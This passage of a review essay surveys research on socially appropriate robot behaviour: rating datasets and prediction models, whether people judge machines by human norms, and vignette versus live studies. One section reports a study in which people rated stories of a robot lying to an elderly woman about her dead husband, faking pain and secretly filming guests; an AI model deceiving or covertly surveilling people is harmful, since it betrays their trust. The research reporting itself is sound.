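where *ŷ* is the predicted rating and *v* the predicted variance. Raising *v* softens the penalty for a miss but increases the second term, so claiming to be uncertain about everything doesn't pay. For the ten people above, the penalty is lowest when *ŷ* is 3 and *v* is 4, the largest variance possible on this scale. The robot would then have good reason not to treat the 3 as indifference, though it still wouldn't know which group its owner belonged to.

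Tjomsland and colleagues tested this by adding artificial disagreement to the data. For seven of the eight actions, they changed the ratings to 1 in half of the dataset and to 5 in the other half. In the example they show, the network's estimates of variance were high for those seven actions and low for the eighth. They used artificial ratings because they considered the real ones too similar for such a test, so it remains unclear how well the method detects ordinary differences of opinion.

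Other projects settle disagreements by vote. For *RobotEQ* (2026), a benchmark of pictures taken from a robot's point of view, three people judged each action. If they gave three different answers, the researchers asked more people until one answer had a majority. Many raters can still disagree with the majority answer. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) reduced the MANNERS-DB ratings to acceptable or unacceptable and found that the average rater agreed with the majority only 73.6 per cent of the time.

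### Asking people for their reasons

One response to disagreement is to find out what people are worried about. In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) sorted raters' written explanations under seven headings, such as whether people were busy, whether the action was safe and whether the robot was too close. They used MannersDB+, an extended dataset with 1,000 scenes for each of three robots (Pepper, the smaller Nao and the larger PR2) and ratings of nine actions.

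The GRACE system first predicts whether people would agree about a scene. If so, it uses the ratings that a language model predicts from a description of the scene. If not, a second network corrects those ratings using a person's explanation. The table shows the results of this correction when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, supplied the initial ratings.

| Method | Error in points | Correlation with people's ratings |
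|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Corrected by a network trained on ratings | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| Corrected with the help of explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |

The language model seems to have contributed little to the final result. Doğan and colleagues tried five language models, and with explanations the error fell to 1.08 or 1.09 for all of them. A network that used only the scene's features, with no language model, had an error of 1.21. Most of the improvement from 1.21 came from the explanations.

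The explanations, however, came from the same people whose ratings the system had to predict. Someone who writes that the robot is too close has more or less revealed that they gave a low rating. In a home, the robot would have to get the explanation before it acted. Doğan and colleagues intend it to ask only when people are likely to disagree, but they found such cases hard to predict. On MannersDB+, their classifiers were right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the older dataset, the best reached 64 per cent. People who tried the same task did no better than chance. Doğan and colleagues suspect that MannersDB+ has too few ratings to measure disagreement reliably, with about three per scene compared with fifteen in the older dataset.

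### Predicting one person's ratings

Film services face a similar problem, because a film that half the audience loves and half hates is not an average film. They predict what a viewer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, do the same with raters in place of viewers and scenes in place of films. Roughly, their model calculates:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + scene's offset + match

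The model represents the rater, the scene and the action each as a list of numbers. To calculate the match, it multiplies the three lists together position by position and adds up the results. Suppose one position happens to capture noise. A rater who hates noise might have −1 there, a room where people are resting 1, and vacuuming 1.5, which lowers the predicted rating by 1.5 points. For a rater with 0 in that position, the noise would make no difference. The model learns such patterns by fitting the ratings, so no one has to specify that noise matters or who dislikes it. A further term depends only on the scene and the action, which helps when a rater has given few ratings.

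MannersDB+ contains 9,238 sets of ratings from 444 people, or about 21 scenes per person. Ozbey and colleagues first trained five kinds of network on the scenes alone, then added information about the raters, which reduced the error for all five. The best network's error fell from 1.26 to 1.09 points, and its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.57. The  share of variation in the ratings that it explained therefore rose from about a tenth to about a third.

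The result matters to the dispute about averaging because, if raters differed only through carelessness, knowing who gave a rating wouldn't help to predict it. But part of the gain may come from the leniency term, which accounts for people who give high ratings to everything. Learning this lowers a model's error but doesn't help it choose better actions, because leniency raises a person's ratings of all nine actions equally and leaves their order unchanged. The published errors and correlations don't separate leniency from real differences in what people mind.

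Ozbey and colleagues also tested the method on SocNav1, a dataset about robots moving around people, in which 12 raters gave about 773 ratings each. The best model's correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94, since the scene alone already predicted the ratings very well. On both datasets, the first few ratings helped most, which matters because few people will rate hundreds of pictures before using a robot. But nearly everyone in the MannersDB+ test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the model would work for someone new.

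A questionnaire might help models predict what strangers prefer. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people 78 questions about their background, personality and trust in robots. The participants then chose their favourites among five acceptable actions in each of 1,800 scenes. Profiles drawn from the questionnaires improved all 18 vision-language models' predictions of these choices, by between 2 and 17 points on a 100-point scale. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers reported whichever part of the profile worked best for each pairing of model and participant, and the complete profile was not always the most useful.

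Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what they wanted a robot to do, whereas the other studies asked what was appropriate. A robot that serves one owner must predict both when anyone else is in the room.

### Learning new settings without forgetting old ones

A robot that has learned how to behave in a living room may later have to work in an office, where the same arrangement of people can call for different behaviour. Starting a conversation with a group may be welcome at home but disruptive in a meeting. If engineers continue training the robot's network only on offices, the new training can overwrite what it learned about homes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

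Tjomsland and colleagues encountered this when they taught their networks 16 actions one after another, counting an action within a circle and the same action along an arrow separately. The plain network's error rose from 0.46 to 0.97. The Bayesian network's rose only from 0.48 to 0.63, because its training changed the least uncertain weights the least. Some of the increase in both cases came from having fewer examples of each action.

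Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues extended this work from new actions to new places in *Mind the Context* (August 2026). They trained a network on simulated images of Pepper in a home, two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office, in that order. They processed the people and animals in each image separately from their surroundings. To keep the network from forgetting what it had learned, they kept 60 earlier images and mixed them into the later training.

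The final error was 0.78 points. After the network had learned later settings, its error on earlier ones rose by an average of 0.02 points with the stored images and 0.08 without them. Dividing the images made less difference. A network that saw whole images had an error of 0.79, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs, though it forgot slightly more, at 0.04 points. The order of the settings hardly mattered. Keeping a few old examples therefore seems to limit forgetting fairly well and to take few resources, at least for six simulated places with the same robot and the same nine actions.

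### Comparing the errors

The models in these studies were predicting different things, so the rise in their errors over time doesn't mean that models got worse. The last column of the table shows the error a model would have if it predicted each scene's true average perfectly and single ratings typically differed from that average by 1 point.

| Study | What the model had to predict | Error in points | Error of a perfect average |
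|---|---|---|---|
| Tjomsland and colleagues | Apparently the mean of about 15 ratings | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Karpinski and colleagues | Mean of about 3 ratings | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ozbey and colleagues | One person's rating | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Much of the difference between 0.48 and 1.09 could come from the number of raters, because averaging removed the most disagreement in the study with the lowest figure.

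A model can also keep its error low by always guessing near the middle, if most average ratings are fairly close together. Karpinski and colleagues tried a very small vision-language model that had no training on the ratings. Its predictions correlated slightly negatively with people's ratings, yet its error was 0.86, only 0.08 worse than the best system's. The correlation of 0.55 that their own system achieved is better evidence that it had learned something about the scenes.

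### Judging a room from outside

Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly would only predict what people say about pictures of a simulated room. The quarrelling couple would appear in MANNERS-DB as two adults, a certain distance apart, with no music playing. A couple planning a holiday could produce the same 29 numbers, and the model would then have to give both couples the same prediction, however many ratings it learned from. The scenes are also still images, so they can't show that a quarrel ended ten minutes ago.

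Raters also judge scenes they are not part of. Tjomsland and colleagues expected people to rate conversation as less appropriate when the robot was extremely close, but the ratings were highest at the closest distances. In the hallway experiment, a real robot drove towards people, and they stopped it 0.77 metres away on average. The tasks were different, and conversation gives a robot a reason to come close. Still, people can more easily accept a robot's closeness when they are only looking at a picture of it.

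Raters may also have been judging usefulness along with manners. They rated serving food slightly lower when the room was empty, and one explained that the robot could not "provide services to others" there, which would make serving food pointless but not rude. A model trained on these ratings learns a mixture of politeness and usefulness, which may suit a household robot but isn't quite what the scale was meant to measure.

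The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Tjomsland and colleagues used a simulation because it is hard to vary one detail of a real party while controlling the rest, and they accept that their models probably miss nuances that matter in real homes. They suggest scenes with movement, real settings and pictures from the robot's viewpoint as next steps. Zhang and Soh assume that outside observers can reliably judge other people's reactions, and cite psychological research on how people infer each other's mental states. The assumption is reasonable for a person standing in the way of a vacuum cleaner, but less so for someone hiding their annoyance. Zhang and colleagues state that benchmark results are not evidence that a robot is ready for use.

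Ozbey and colleagues offer the most practical answer, which is to treat the ratings as a starting point. A robot would begin with what it had learned from pictures, then adjust when its owner corrected or interrupted it. This would replace strangers' opinions with the reactions of the people who live with the robot. But people often put up with behaviour they dislike, especially in front of guests. If an owner was too polite to stop the robot from vacuuming, it would wrongly learn that vacuuming was appropriate then.

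## Do people judge machines by the norms they apply to each other?

An owner who lets a robot keep vacuuming in front of guests may do so to spare the guests a fuss, or out of politeness to the robot. Whether people apply their norms to machines matters for every model of appropriateness, because much of the evidence behind the models is about people. Brown and Levinson studied how people talk to each other, and the grids of behaviours and situations cover people eating, reading and shouting. If the same norms apply to machines, an engineer can reuse ratings of human waiters for a robot waiter. Otherwise, someone has to collect new ratings for robot waiters, and perhaps a separate set for voice assistants.

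People might also apply the same norm to different facts. Suppose people expect junior staff to be deferential and regard every robot as junior. A robot head waiter that spoke like a human head waiter would then seem presumptuous, even though the norm is the same. An engineer could keep that norm and would only need to find out how people see robots.

The most famous claim on the subject is about how people treat machines, but designers mostly need to know how people expect machines to behave. Someone may say "please" to a voice assistant and still not mind when it interrupts them. People's courtesy towards machines is therefore only indirect evidence of the courtesy they expect in return.

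### Politeness to a computer

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people's interactions with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", just like their interactions with each other. They held that this is true of everyone and that thinking about it doesn't stop it. The human brain, they reasoned, evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so it has no separate way of responding to a machine that offers praise. In their view the response is automatic, and people can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" theory.

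The original experiment, published in 1994, relied on people's tendency to judge a performance more kindly when the performer asks them about it than when a third party does. Students at Stanford University worked through 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer told all of them that they had answered eight questions correctly, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the session on the same computer, ten on an identical one in the next room, and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the one next door. Answers given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

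Groups of ten are too small for a reliable estimate. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with the original script and 132 people in the Netherlands, but without the paper group. The average was 5.7 in both computer groups. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, while the new data are consistent with a difference of at most about a third of one. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the same idea with a robot, in a looser replication of *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), and their data didn't support it either.

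Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new. In the early 1990s, a computer that praised itself was a novelty even to students who used one every day. Another possibility is that people now assume all computers are connected, so they were equally polite in both rooms. The averages are slight evidence against this, since 5.7 is close to the polite score of 1994, not the frank one, but the two samples are too different for a firm comparison. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect but that older adults do, especially those aged 43 to 51. If familiarity alone removed the effect, people who have used computers for decades should have lost it too. The effect may depend on how new computers were when someone first learned to use them.

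None of this settles how people treat chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but predicts that the theory still holds for chatbots, because they are new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. *Talking body* reviews other early findings, including people's preference for computers that flatter them and their higher opinion of a computer labelled as a teammate. No one has yet tested these findings with a replication as close as Heyselaar's. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) still presents it as established that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers.

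Results are more mixed in games where people can cooperate or take advantage of each other. People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap known as the machine penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, the gap closed when the machine, run by a language model, played fairly, but not when it was selfish or endlessly generous. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that labelling one member of a mostly human group as an AI did not reduce cooperation. Participants saw only the group's combined behaviour, so they had little chance to single out the machine. By contrast, in *One size fits all?*, people did not show robots the small considerations they show each other, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone automatically responds socially to machines is too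 strong. How people treat a machine seems to depend on what it does and how much of its behaviour they can see.

### Sacrificing one to save four

Researchers usually study how people judge a machine's own conduct by writing a scene twice, once with a person and once with a machine. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) made the first such comparison of moral judgements about people and robots, in two online experiments with 316 participants. In its dilemma, a train carrying four miners through a coal mine has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there.

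Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They generally thought the repairman was permitted to switch the train, but blamed him more for switching it than for leaving it alone. If a robot left the train alone because people blame a man least for that choice, they would therefore blame the robot more than they blame him.

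The difference depended on how the robot looked and how the story was worded. In three further studies, which Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, drawings of the decision-maker accompanied the story. People judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a man, but they did not judge a humanlike robot differently. In earlier work, the difference had disappeared when the story drew attention to the victims, for instance by saying that the robot would direct the train "toward the single miner". Since a drawing or a phrase can remove the difference, people probably don't have a settled, separate rule for robots. They gave similar reasons for their judgements of robots and humans, mostly about the number of lives and whether the decision-maker had a choice, although about 30 per cent rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent at all.

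People also consider whether victims are innocent, not just how many a robot saves. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. Many would prefer that machines didn't make such choices at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion across nine studies, which included medical, legal and military decisions, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Someone can consistently believe that a robot should not control the switch, but that it should save the four if it does.

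These are moral norms, and people may apply manners to machines more readily. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* describes two studies of children aged five and six. On matters of convention, the children gave about the same ratings to scenes with people and scenes with robots. On moral matters, they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. However, the difference between the two studies fell just short of statistical significance, and the moral question was partly about whose life counts, an issue that rules of etiquette don't have to settle.

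### Colleagues, inspectors and teachers

In Brown and Levinson's formula, the need for careful wording in a request rises with the social distance between speaker and hearer and with the hearer's power over the speaker. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, measured how people perceive both factors for robots. Half of the 88 German-speaking participants read about pairs of people, and half read about a person and a robot. They used sliders to rate how close the two characters were and how much authority the first had over the second.

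Participants generally rated a person as having more authority over a robot colleague or assistant than over a human one, and as less close to it. The differences were clearest for a long-time colleague, where both authority and closeness changed. Participants rated a robot parking inspector and a robot that controlled admission to a restaurant much like humans in those jobs. An inspector's authority comes from the parking rules, so perhaps it matters less who enforces them. But with 44 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

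These results suggest that researchers could keep the formula and change its inputs. In the invented example of the robot waiter asking a cook on her break to change tables, the request had a weight of 5, with distance and power each counting for 1. If the cook feels less close to a robot, raising distance to 2, and thinks she has authority over it, raising power to 3, the weight becomes 8. A casual "take table six" might then sound cheeky from the robot but not from a human colleague.

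Lumer and Buschmeier did not test any wording, so it is still unknown whether people would want the robot to be more polite. The same wording may also mean something different coming from a machine. UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness* summarises research which found that people interpret polite phrases differently depending on the activity and on whether they believe they are talking to a person or a machine. The research also found that many long-standing claims about which phrases express friendliness and which express distance were wrong even for conversations between people.

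Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, covered a wider range of relationships. They asked 432 adults in the United States to imagine the world in ten years' time and judge how each party in a relationship should behave. The seven relationships were:

- fellow workers
- supervisor and assistant
- teacher and student
- mental health provider and patient
- customer and seller
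- long-term romantic partners
- close friends

The pair was either two people or a person and a superintelligent AI, depending on the group. The questions covered four kinds of norm from a theory set out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025). Care means supporting someone without expecting anything back, hierarchy is about who has authority over whom, transaction means fair exchange, and mating covers romantic and sexual behaviour. Each kind of relationship combines these norms differently. Romantic partners, for example, owe each other a lot of care and, in egalitarian societies, little or no obedience.

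Reinecke and colleagues compared the answers using a statistic that runs from 0, when two sets of answers have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap. For romance between teacher and student it was 0.08, since people thought this inappropriate whether or not the teacher was an AI. For transaction between romantic partners it was 0.15, also a close match. But people often resisted norms of care and romance between a person and an AI that they endorsed between two people. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship; for example, they wanted a student to be the equal of an AI teacher.

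Every kind of norm and every relationship carried over only in part, so a designer can't assume that a tutoring program may behave like a teacher just because it teaches. It could probably be as reserved as a teacher, but not give orders like one. However, participants were answering about an imagined future, and the word "superintelligent" may have made them more protective of human authority than they would be with an ordinary homework assistant.

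### Robots that lie, swear and clean

Some studies describe only a machine, which makes them much less informative on this question. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone. Participants rated approval from −100 to 100 and deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

| What the robot does | Approval | Deceptiveness | Readers who thought someone else was deceptive too |
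|---|---|---|---|
| Lets an elderly woman believe that her dead husband is alive | 23 | 62 | About 21% |
| Expresses pain while moving a heavy object with a co-worker | −39 | 60 | About 25% |
| Secretly films guests while cleaning a rented home | −75 | 78 | About 80% |

Readers rated the lie about the husband and the faked pain as similarly deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the faked pain. Most could think of a justification for the lie, usually that it spared the woman harm or distress. This looks like how people ordinarily excuse white lies. But a human carer who told the same lie might have scored the same 23, or much higher or lower, and without that comparison we can't tell whether readers applied the same norm to the machine. The stories also differ in setting, purpose and victim, so the scores don't show that people generally mind one type of deception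 more than another.

The last column shows that when the robot filmed the guests, most readers also accused somebody else, usually the owner or manager of the property. They seem to have thought the robot was working for the owner against the guests.

*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (Shippy, Zhang and Fitter, 2025) studied a robot that bumped into tables and dropped things, then said nothing, made a mild remark such as "oops", or swore. In two online studies, with 76 students and 98 other adults, people found the robot warmer and more competent when it said something. Swearing caused more discomfort than a mild remark, although among the students this difference disappeared when the researchers left out the scenes that included a religious oath. In a live trial with 52 people on a university campus, the researchers found no significant difference between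 swearing and "oops".

People have long found blasphemy worse than other swearing, so the students' reaction to the oath suggests that they were applying a familiar norm. But the researchers never showed a clumsy human assistant making the same remarks, so we don't know whether people would tolerate more swearing from a robot or from a waiter.

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which compares 176 people in Germany with 169 in Japan, contributes even less to the question. The Germans were slightly more willing to have cleaning robots in their city, at 5.7 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale. In both countries, people who saw robots as more in keeping with social norms accepted them more. But the survey had no questions about human cleaners, and accepting a robot's presence is different from judging whether it behaves appropriately.

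### Dividing ten pounds

The best evidence comes from Niszczota and Antoniou, because they directly compared machines with people, recruited large representative samples and asked about appropriateness itself. They used Krupka and Weber's task, which pays people for guessing the most common answer, and two well-known games about money.

In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide £10 and the other has to accept the result. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. Rejecting an offer is thus a costly sanction, since a player who turns down £2 to punish a mean offer loses that £2.

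For the Dictator Game, 1,153 people in Britain rated the appropriateness of all 11 ways of dividing the money in whole pounds. One group read that a person, Participant A, made the decision, and the other read that Participant A had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, and this result hardly varied when Niszczota and Antoniou resampled their data. They had predicted that people would expect more generosity from the model, and so would rate a more generous split as the most appropriate when the model decided.

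The ratings around that peak did change. People rated eight of the 11 splits, from giving £0 to £7, as less appropriate when the model made them. The second column of the table shows some of these differences on a scale from −1 to 1. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Amount given or offered, out of 10 | Model divides the money instead of a person | Person rejects a model's offer instead of a person's | Model rejects a person's offer instead of a person doing so |
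|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

The shifts are modest. Neighbouring answers on the scale are two thirds of a point apart, so three people in ten moving down by one answer would produce a difference of 0.20.

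Niszczota and Antoniou interpret the pattern as disapproval of machines that make mean offers, since the drop was larger on average for splits below £5 than for those above it. But an equal split isn't mean, and its rating fell by 0.20, almost as much as any other. They introduce the idea of a norm with a formula in which a player who gives too little has a satisfaction of

*x* − γ(*c* − *c*\*)²

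where *x* is the money the player keeps, *c* the amount given, *c*\* the amount the norm requires and γ how much the player cares about the norm. At the equal split, *c* equals *c*\* and the penalty is zero, however strictly people apply the norm. If ratings worked in the same way, the equal split would score the same whether a person or a model chose it. The drop must come from something besides the norm on sharing, and the obvious candidate is that people dislike the delegation itself.

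The experiment can't confirm this, because its two versions differ both in whether Participant A delegates the decision and in whether a machine makes it. People might have objected just as much if Participant A had asked a friend to divide the money. Participants who had no objection to language models could also have rated them lower because they expected everyone else to.

### Machines that punish unfair offers

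In one study, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it is to reject each offer in the Ultimatum Game. Niszczota and Antoniou expected them to find it less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf, because people usually think of machines as tools, which don't punish anyone. The ratings for a model and for a person didn't differ significantly, overall or for any single offer. People who minded a model dividing the money apparently had no clear objection to a model enforcing fairness.

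Participants may have objected slightly to machines as enforcers. For the three lowest offers, which most deserve punishment, ratings were about 0.1 lower when the model rejected them than when a person did. The correction for 11 tests makes it hard for differences of that size to reach significance, and the margin of error for an offer of zero allows for a drop of up to 0.2, as large as the drop for an equal split in the Dictator Game. The results rule out strong opposition to machines as enforcers but don't show that people see no difference.

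A third group judged a person who rejects an offer from a model. Rejecting a model's stingy offers seemed about as appropriate as rejecting a person's, although Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted it would seem more appropriate. The difference appeared with offers that gave the second player more than half, which seemed more appropriate to reject when they came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou think that people dislike a machine being unfair to the person it works for. If a model gives away 8 of its owner's 10, a recipient who rejects the offer is refusing to profit from the machine's mistake.

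This is plausible, but rejection leaves the owner with nothing, which is worse than 2. Brown and Levinson's idea of face suggests another explanation, which is that refusing a person's generous offer insults the giver, while refusing a model's offer hardly insults anyone. The ratings fit both explanations, but a study could separate them by telling participants that the owner had approved the offer in advance. This would make a refusal insulting again without changing the amounts.

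The ratings also don't match how people behaved in some earlier games. In a 2003 experiment, players reacted more strongly to stingy offers from people than from a computer, apparently because a computer can't intend an insult. In a 2025 experiment, players rejected stingy offers from an AI more often than those from a person, and generous offers less often. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that they measured what people consider appropriate, not what people do, that their game had only one round, and that both samples came from rich Western countries.

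### Role, appearance or motive

Broad standards for people seem to apply fairly well to machines. Whether a person or a machine is acting, people want money divided equally and reject romance between teachers and students. They also regard a robot inspector much like a human one. Their judgments change when the question is who should have authority, give care or affection, or make a grave decision, or whether a person may leave a decision to a machine. A list of acceptable acts drawn up for people is therefore more likely to hold for machines than a description of who may perform them.

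Role explains part of this, but the job title alone isn't enough, because a robot colleague doesn't have a human colleague's standing and an AI teacher doesn't have a human teacher's authority. People seem to treat machines as somebody's helper too, whatever other job they do. Appearance mattered in the coal mine study, where a humanlike robot received the same judgements as a man. But a humanlike appearance can't be necessary, since the language model that divided the money had no body, and machinelike and humanlike robots scored almost the same in Hoffmann's survey on touch.

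Assumed motive is the most flexible explanation, so it calls for caution. Hoffmann thought people accept some touches from robots more readily than from strangers because robots have no ulterior motives. But readers of the story about the rented home immediately suspected a motive and attributed it to the owner. Unless researchers separately measure what people think the machine is for, they can explain lenient judgments by a supposed lack of motives and severe ones by a suspected motive.

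Many of these results fit the idea that people see a machine as acting for somebody. On this view, a helper shouldn't outrank the person it helps, give away its owner's money or spy for a landlord, but it may turn down a bad deal on its owner's behalf. But this explanation was devised after the results were known, as were the five-factor model's explanations of the robot experiments. It also explains little about the coal mine, where the repairman was presumably working for somebody too.

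### An experiment that could decide

The simplest improvement would be to add a group to the Dictator Game in which Participant A delegates the decision to another person. If ratings also fell by 0.2 in that group, people would be objecting to delegation rather than to machines. If ratings didn't fall, the original drop would be due to the machine itself.

To separate the three explanations, researchers could reuse the restaurant scenario and have a human waiter, a humanlike robot or a box on wheels ask the same question, "Would you like to see the desserts?" They would also vary what participants read about the speaker's role and the restaurant's goal. The speaker would either run the dining room or assist the staff, and the restaurant would want the speaker either to sell as many desserts as possible or to leave guests in peace. Each explanation would then yield a prediction that the results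 could contradict.

| If the difference comes from | Then the gap between human and machine should |
|---|---|
| Role | Shrink or vanish when both have the same stated position |
| Appearance | Be smaller for the humanlike robot than for the box |
| Motive | Shrink or vanish when both have the same stated purpose |

The human waiter needs the same variations as the robots. Otherwise, if the robot's ratings drop when it is trying to sell desserts, the reason might only be that people dislike pushiness in any waiter. If opinions varied as much as they did in the Dictator Game, the researchers would need about 300 people in each of the four groups (human or machine, with or without the stated purpose) to detect that a purpose had removed a gap of 0.2. Participants would still be judging described scenes rather than reacting to a robot at their own table.

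A larger version would answer the engineer's question about reusing human data. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* proposes asking the same question about a human and an AI, such as how important it is for a teacher to offer encouragement. Researchers could do this for a whole grid of behaviours and situations, leaving out acts that make no sense for a machine, and calculate for every cell

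difference = rating for the machine − rating for the person

If people rated a machine's actions slightly lower than a person's, by about the same amount everywhere, the best action in each situation would be the same for both. A model built on ratings of human behaviour would then need only one correction. A difference that varied with the situation would matter if it changed the order of the actions. In the Dictator Game, the difference ranged from −0.21 to +0.07 and the equal split still rated highest, so a language model that relied on ratings of human behaviour would still have chosen the right split. If offering dessert rated highest for human waiters but keeping away rated highest for robots, a robot waiter that relied on the ratings for humans would choose the wrong action, and its designers would have to collect separate ratings for robots.

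## Do vignettes and thought experiments predict real encounters?

The easiest way to collect separate ratings for robot waiters is to describe or film a robot offering dessert and ask people online what they think. This is cheap, every participant sees the same behaviour, and a badly judged offer doesn't disturb real diners. But someone answering at home has no companion at the table, risks no embarrassment in front of other guests, and can't wave the robot away.

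Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether people judge a robot online or in person. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) cites some experiments in which online effects also appeared in person and differed only in size, and others that suggest differences in kind. Online ratings still put a robot's options in the right order if only the size differs, but a robot that relies on them may choose the wrong option if live reactions differ in kind.

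### Building a vignette study

Changing one detail of a vignette and nothing else takes some care. Shippy and colleagues filmed each of their swearing robot's accidents once, then edited each film into three versions that varied what, if anything, the robot said. The robot's movements were identical in all three, so they couldn't explain a difference in the ratings. The researchers also put different clocks in the background to make viewers less likely to notice that the footage was repeated.

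The researcher also decides who judges and how many versions each person sees. If everyone sees every version, lenient and strict raters affect all versions equally, but participants may work out what the study is about. Showing each person only one version makes this harder to guess but requires more participants.

The medium also affects what participants judge. A written vignette leaves the robot's size, voice and speed to the reader's imagination, so two readers may be judging different machines. A picture shows what the robot looks like, a video adds movement and timing, and an interactive simulation also lets participants respond.

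Participants fill in whatever the researcher leaves out, so a few words of introduction can produce the result. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, showed 64 people the same 16-second animation, in which a remotely operated robot opens a refrigerator, looks inside and closes it. Half had read that the operator was "your sister", who wanted to see the remodelled kitchen. The others had read that she was a home appraiser they had never met in person. The first group was more comfortable by 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a random member of that group would be more comfortable than a random member of the other about 73 times in 100. The difference appeared again when 41 people saw both versions.

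It was reasonable for the participants to care who was looking through their fridge. But if a researcher wants to know whether robots may open fridges and mentions a sister only to make the story flow, the ratings would largely reflect how participants feel about the sister's involvement.

### The same robot on film and in the room

Woods, Walters and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*. In a mock living room, a robot brought a TV remote control to 15 seated people from the front, the left and the right. The same people also watched a film of the robot bringing it to an actor. The table gives some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the published answers, shows how often a person's live and film answers would have matched by chance.

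| Question | Same answer live and on film | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which direction did you like most? | 57% | 44% |
| Which did you like least? | 85% | 74% |
| Was the speed too slow, about right or too fast? | 87% | 47% |

The film predicted individuals' opinions of the speed well, but it predicted their favourite direction only slightly better than chance. It predicted the group's preferences about direction better, because nearly everyone liked the approach from the front least, both live and on film. Many participants had no strong preference between left and right, so they might also have chosen differently in two live trials.

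One problem in the live trials was that some participants had stretched out their legs, so the robot stopped at their feet, too far away for them to reach the remote control. A trial with an actor who sits neatly would not reveal this problem.

*Methodological Issues in HRI* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006), a larger study with 42 people, added conditions in which people stood or sat at a table. Comfort ratings were again similar live and on film. But people at a table judged approaches from the front more efficient than approaches from behind when they watched the film, and showed no clear preference in the live trials.

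Woods and colleagues warn that films will probably work less well the more a scene depends on interaction. They cite research showing that babies happily interact with their mothers over live video but become distressed by a recording, in which the mother no longer responds. For example, a robot that interrupts a conversation has to respond to what people do next, while one crossing a room can follow a fixed path.

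Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *VID2REAL HRI*, planned their film and their live encounter together. A four-legged robot at the entrance to a building needed somebody to press the button that opened the door. It either only waited, turned its head towards the person and then the door, asked for help, or turned its head and asked. The researchers filmed each version at the real door from a pedestrian's point of view, and 385 people watched all four online. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the person in the film represented what they would have done. The average rating was 3.37 when the robot only waited and 4.38 when it turned its head and asked.

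The researchers then staged these two versions at the same door for 26 people, with a hidden operator controlling the robot. Eleven of 13 people opened the door when the robot turned its head and asked, compared with one of 13 when it only waited. People also rated the asking robot as more socially intelligent, by 0.68 points online and 0.52 in person. Responses to the film correctly predicted which behaviour would work better and how few people the live study would need to show it.

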